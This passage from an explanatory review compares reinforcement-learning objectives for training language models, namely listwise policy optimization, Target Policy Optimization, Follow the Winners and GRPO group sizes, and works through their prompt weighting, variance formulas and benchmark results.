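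A larger experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The forward version took 70 steps to match the best score GRPO reached in 200, then surpassed it. The reverse version had about the same pass@1 as GRPO but preserved pass@k better.

For code, each model wrote eight programs for each of 1,000 held-out problems. The forward version won every pass@k comparison, so it must have beaten all three baselines on pass@8 for code, but Qu and colleagues show the results only as curves and give no figures for the size of its lead. Those figures would have been especially useful for judging whether lists help when scores carry more information, because the code reward is the only one of the four that is finely graded.

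### When the answers no longer compete

Qu and colleagues also tried fitting the same targets pointwise. This method multiplies each answer's log-probability by its target share and leaves out the comparison with the policy's current shares. In the example, the correct answer gets a coefficient of +0.75 and each wrong answer gets +0.04, so training pushes up the probability of all eight. When they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH this way, its performance dropped severely.

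The cause is clearest when every answer in a group is wrong. The listwise update is then zero, but the pointwise one gives each answer a coefficient of +0.125. On fresh samples these equal pushes cancel on average, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average update, but they don't cancel within a single batch, where they add a lot of noise. Haldar and colleagues' total-variation loss, which did well on rankings, is also pointwise, but it lowers the probability of poor answers. The missing downward push therefore probably matters more here than treating answers one at a time.

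### Lists or prompt weights

The reverse version's wins are harder to explain than the forward version's. The main runs made two updates per round, each on half of the prompts. The reverse version's first update uses the same coefficients as GRPO, and the policy has moved only one step before the second. Its lead must therefore come from that one step of drift, slightly different clipping, or chance. When Qu and colleagues made only one update per round on Countdown, the reverse version's curve was practically the same as GRPO's, as their theorem predicts.

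The forward version still learned faster than GRPO in that test and reached a higher pass@k, so it must differ from the first update. With right-or-wrong rewards, both updates are multiples of g⁺ − g⁻, the mean gradient of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. They therefore have the same direction within a group and can differ only in how much each prompt counts. The table gives the factor that multiplies g⁺ − g⁻, divided by its value when half the answers are correct.

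| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO | Forward LPO with GRPO's scaling | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.63 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

So the forward version weights prompts almost exactly as MaxRL does, and MaxRL already had a higher pass@k than GRPO in its own tests. Matching τ doesn't make these weights equal. The forward version also beat MaxRL, but with MaxRL's scaling it shifts even more weight to hard prompts, from 1.75 to 2.29 in the first row. At least part of the apparent advantage of lists may therefore come from emphasising hard problems.

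This may not be the whole explanation. On Countdown, LPO's advantage over GRPO was largest in small groups. In groups of two, each method gives all untied groups the same weight, so the first update of LPO's forward version is GRPO's multiplied by 0.76. A run with the listwise loss and GRPO's prompt weights would settle the question.

### Target Policy Optimization

In *Target Policy Optimization* (TPO), Kaddour (2026) independently developed nearly the same method as the forward version of LPO. TPO also standardises the scores in a group, builds a target list and fits the policy to it with the forward divergence. The two methods differ in their starting shares, which are equal in LPO but in TPO are proportional to the answers' probabilities under the policy that wrote them.

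This matters for long answers, whose probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose a correct answer has a log-probability of −60 and a wrong one −50. The correct answer's share starts at 0.00005, and its target is 0.0003. If TPO's formula is taken literally, the model would barely learn from this pair, while LPO would give the correct answer a coefficient of +0.38 and the wrong one −0.38.

Most of Kaddour's experiments use tiny models and very sparse rewards. In one, a two-layer transformer had to convert one sequence of tokens into another and earned a reward only if the whole output was correct. With sequences of ten tokens and eight answers per prompt, TPO's final error was 7.4 per cent and GRPO's was 50.4 per cent. When Kaddour removed the starting shares from the target, TPO's error rose above 99 per cent.

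Kaddour also trained two language models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using 16 answers per prompt and changing only the loss. On GSM8K, TPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but both ended at about 85 to 87 per cent. On graph colouring, a logic task, the larger model's score stayed near zero for 300 steps with GRPO but reached about 0.96 with TPO. The smaller model scored about 0.81 with GRPO and 0.96 with TPO. These scores are from the training problems, and Kaddour leaves harder mathematics and larger models to future work.

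The pattern fits the explanation based on prompt weights. For a simple choice among ten options, Kaddour calculates how strongly each method trains on a prompt that the model gets right 10 per cent of the time. If training directly on the correct answer has a weight of 1, TPO has a weight of 0.73 and GRPO has a weight of 0.33. When the success rate is 90 per cent, TPO's weight is 0.96 and GRPO's is 3. TPO therefore weights easy and hard prompts much more equally than GRPO does, which should help most when successes are rare.

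Reusing old samples also explains some of the difference. Kaddour's small-model runs usually made four passes over each batch, and GRPO's error varied erratically with the number of passes. It was 4.3 per cent with one pass, 37.6 per cent with two and 1.1 per cent with sixteen. TPO's error stayed below 2.3 per cent throughout, since its update shrinks as the policy approaches the target.

A result from Kaddour complicates the case for discarding groups in which all the answers get the same score. Removing these groups' contribution from GRPO raised its error from 6.3 to 29.7 per cent. The answers in these groups have zero advantage, but this version of GRPO also applies a KL penalty to them. After other groups have moved the policy, the penalty on these groups pulls it back towards the version that wrote the answers. DAPO also filters out these groups, but it has no KL penalty, so its filter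 doesn't remove this stabilising effect.

### Picking winners from a buffer

LPO and TPO need several answers to the same prompt, but an agent investigating a security incident on a live system may not be able to restart from the same state. De Vries and colleagues designed Follow the Winners for such cases. It adapts the cross-entropy method, an older optimisation technique that repeatedly samples candidates, keeps the best and fits the sampling distribution to them.

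The method stores recent attempts at many tasks in a buffer. It draws small random batches from it, keeps the highest-scoring attempts in each and trains the model to make them more likely. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lucky attempt with an extreme score can't dominate training. For example, if the method draws six attempts and keeps three, the best attempt in a large buffer has twice the average chance of selection, an attempt in the middle has about the average chance, and the worst three have none.

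In tests with language models, Follow the Winners matched GRPO and PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on Search-R1, where a model answers questions with a search engine. It was also more stable than REINFORCE++, another method that works without same-prompt groups. The Search-R1 baselines come from published results, so the runs may differ in more than the objective.

This is evidence that training can work without either a value model or same-prompt groups. It is weaker evidence on whether lists or scores work better, because the method changes both the source of the answers and the objective. A drawback of comparing attempts at different tasks is that an attempt may win only because its task was easy.

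### Two answers per prompt

GRPO's groups usually have at least eight answers, on the theory that a larger group gives a better estimate of the average reward. In *It Takes Two*, Wu and colleagues argue that GRPO is a contrast between correct and wrong answers. If so, one of each should be enough, and they tested this by comparing groups of two with groups of sixteen.

Both versions made ten passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems and used 512 answers per update. Each update covered 256 prompts with groups of two answers, or 32 prompts with groups of 16. The runs with groups of two therefore generated an eighth as many answers and made an eighth as many updates, and Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate eightfold to compensate.

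Training on groups of two answers kept 98.1 per cent of the performance of training on groups of sixteen, while using 12.5 per cent of the samples and 21 per cent of the training time. The table shows plain averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model and training set | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, 2 answers | Accuracy, 16 answers | Pass@32, 2 answers | Pass@32, 16 answers | Hours, 2 and 16 answers |
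|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 2.1 and 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 2.4 and 9.3 |
| Distilled DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 61.7 | 63.6 | 7.1 and 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO subset | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 55.1 | 55.6 | 2.1 and 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO subset | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 59.7 | 57.9 | 3.6 and 17.7 |

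The figure of 98.1 per cent slightly overstates how well groups of two did, because it includes what the models could do before training. Groups of two kept about 94 per cent of the improvement in average accuracy, which is still very good for an eighth of the samples.

Some individual results were much worse with two answers than with sixteen. The distilled DeepSeek model's pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 46.8 per cent with two answers and 56.4 with sixteen, a gap of about three problems. On AMC 2023, both Qwen models trained on the DAPO subset lost more than four points of accuracy with two answers. Other results were much better with two answers, such as a pass@32 on OlympiadBench of 45.2 per cent, compared with 39.8 with sixteen.

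For code, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and plotted its test reward against training time. They conclude that comparing two answers also works for programming, but they report no final scores, so the mathematics results are much better evidence.

With a strong model, both answers in a pair are often correct, so the pair contributes nothing to training. Wu and colleagues therefore tried replacing such pairs with new samples. In a longer run on MATH, training on pairs with this change overtook training on groups of sixteen answers and took less time.

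### Rare successes

Small groups may miss the rare correct answers to hard problems. If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, a group of sixteen answers contains at least one correct answer 28 per cent of the time, and a group of two only 4 per cent.

Wu and colleagues reply that the number of answers over the whole of training is what counts. Eight visits with two answers each produce sixteen answers, and the chance that at least one is correct is

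1 − (1 − p₀)² × (1 − p₁)² × … × (1 − p₇)²

where p₀ to p₇ are the success rates at the successive visits. If the rate never changes, this is the same 28 per cent. If training raises it by half a percentage point between visits, the chance becomes 46 per cent, because the later answers come from a better model. A group of sixteen drawn all at once can't benefit in this way.

One of the argument's two assumptions is that both versions generate the same total number of answers, which was not true in the experiment. Over ten passes, each problem got 20 answers in the small groups and 160 in the large ones. At a constant success rate of 2 per cent, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 33 per cent with 20 answers and 96 per cent with 160.

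The other assumption is that the success rate never falls below where it started. This is reasonable on average, but training on some problems can make correct answers to others less likely. After training on MATH, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@32 on AMC 2023 fell from 85.3 per cent to 81.5 with groups of two and 80.8 with groups of sixteen. This shows that rare solutions can become rarer, but AMC 2023 was a test set, so it doesn't show what happened on the training problems.

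Group size also affects how much a model learns from a rare correct answer. After GRPO's scaling, a lone success gets an advantage of +3.87 in a group of sixteen, but +1 in a pair. The larger group therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly, even if both versions find equally many. In the tests with tiny models, GRPO's error fell from 19.4 per cent with groups of four to 4.4 per cent with groups of 32. Kaddour notes that the larger groups found more successes and also reinforced each one more strongly.

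The results on AIME 2025, the hardest of the five benchmarks for most of the models, are consistent with a small loss on hard problems. Groups of two had lower accuracy in four of the five runs and averaged 0.9 points lower across all five.

### The best group size for a fixed number of answers

How should a developer who can afford N answers per update divide them between prompts? Zhou and colleagues approached this through their proof that a group update is an average over pairs, and Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, refined the result. With B prompts and G answers to each, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is

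error = c₁/B + c₂/(B × G) + c₃/(B × G × (G − 1))

The constant c₁ measures how much the gradient varies from prompt to prompt, and c₂ measures the noise from individual answers. The last term is the extra noise from estimating the average reward with only G − 1 other answers. Since B × G = N, the error can also be written as

error = (c₁ × G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1)) / N

Larger groups increase the first term, because they leave room for fewer prompts, and reduce the last. The sum is smallest when c₁ = c₃/(G − 1)², which gives

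best G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

If c₃ is 225 times c₁, the best group size is 16. The part of the error that depends on group size is then 31 in units of c₁, compared with 40 for groups of eight, 39 for groups of 32 and 227 for pairs. Halving or doubling the best size increases this part by less than a third, while using pairs makes it about seven times as large. Pairs would be the best choice only if c₃ were less than twice c₁.

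The formula doesn't include N, so Zhou and colleagues call the best size universal, meaning that it depends on the data and the model but not on the training budget. Gong and colleagues found that the best size can still change as the model learns, so they re-estimate it at intervals from a small extra sample. A correction prevents enormous groups when the estimate of c₁ is close to zero. The whole procedure added 7 to 10 per cent to the training time.

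They tested the method on Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics problems from DAPO. The table shows average accuracy on ten benchmarks, in per cent.

| Answers per prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 40.8 | 43.7 | 44.2 | 41.4 | 44.5 | 45.1 |

The adaptive method scored highest, but only by 0.7 points. Groups of 32 scored about three points below groups of both 16 and 64. The formula can't explain this dip, because its error has a single minimum. Chance differences between runs are therefore probably larger than the adaptive method's lead. The results on GSM8K and synthetic puzzles are more convincing, because they are averages of five runs and the adaptive method was generally ahead throughout training. On code, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with adaptive groups had the highest average pass rate on all three benchmarks, but the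 highest pass@8 on only one.

The formula also leaves out parts of GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation, repeated updates on one batch and the KL penalty. It minimises the error in one gradient, which may not produce the best model.

### Why pairs can still work

By the formula, pairs give a noisy gradient, yet *It Takes Two* reports that they train nearly as good a model. Both can be right, because they hold different things constant. The formula compares ways of dividing a fixed number of answers within an update. Wu and colleagues fixed the number of passes through the problems, so training with pairs took far fewer updates, which saved most of the computation.

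Each update contained 512 answers in both versions, and Wu and colleagues argue that this keeps the noise down. It does for c₂, the part of the noise that depends only on the number of answers. Compared with groups of sixteen, pairs have an eighth of the error from differences between prompts but 15 times the error from the poorly estimated average. If c₂ is large compared with these two errors, group size hardly affects the total. A noisier gradient also still points the right way on average, so a model can make good progress with it.

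The learning rate matters too. *It Takes Two* multiplied it by eight for the pairs, a sensible adjustment that makes it harder to attribute the result to group size alone. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) found that the learning rate and the number of prompts per step can each change which of two prompt-selection methods looks better.

Other experiments keep the number of steps constant, so larger groups require more samples. The gains are usually small. *Search-E1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent. Reducing the group from five answers to three lowered its score by 0.9 points, while increasing it from five to eight raised the score by 0.1 points and used 46 per cent more compute. In *C-GRPO* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.8 per cent with eight answers to 54.2 with sixteen and 55.3 with 128. The full 2.5-point gain is within the uncertainty of a single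 run.

Larger groups may help more on hard problems, at least for strong models. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO using 16 and 64 answers per prompt. The larger groups raised its best score on AIME 2024 from 31.1 to 40.1 per cent, but raised its score on the easier MATH500 only from 89.0 to 89.6. An 8-billion-parameter model gained nothing on either benchmark.

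The total compute budget probably matters too, though it isn't in the formula. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. For the same compute, small groups gave better results when the budget was low, and large groups did when it was high. The formula covers only a single update, so this doesn't contradict it. Many rough updates may achieve more than a few precise ones early in training, and precision may become more valuable once the easy gains are gone. Gong and colleagues leave open how to choose the group size and the number of updates together.
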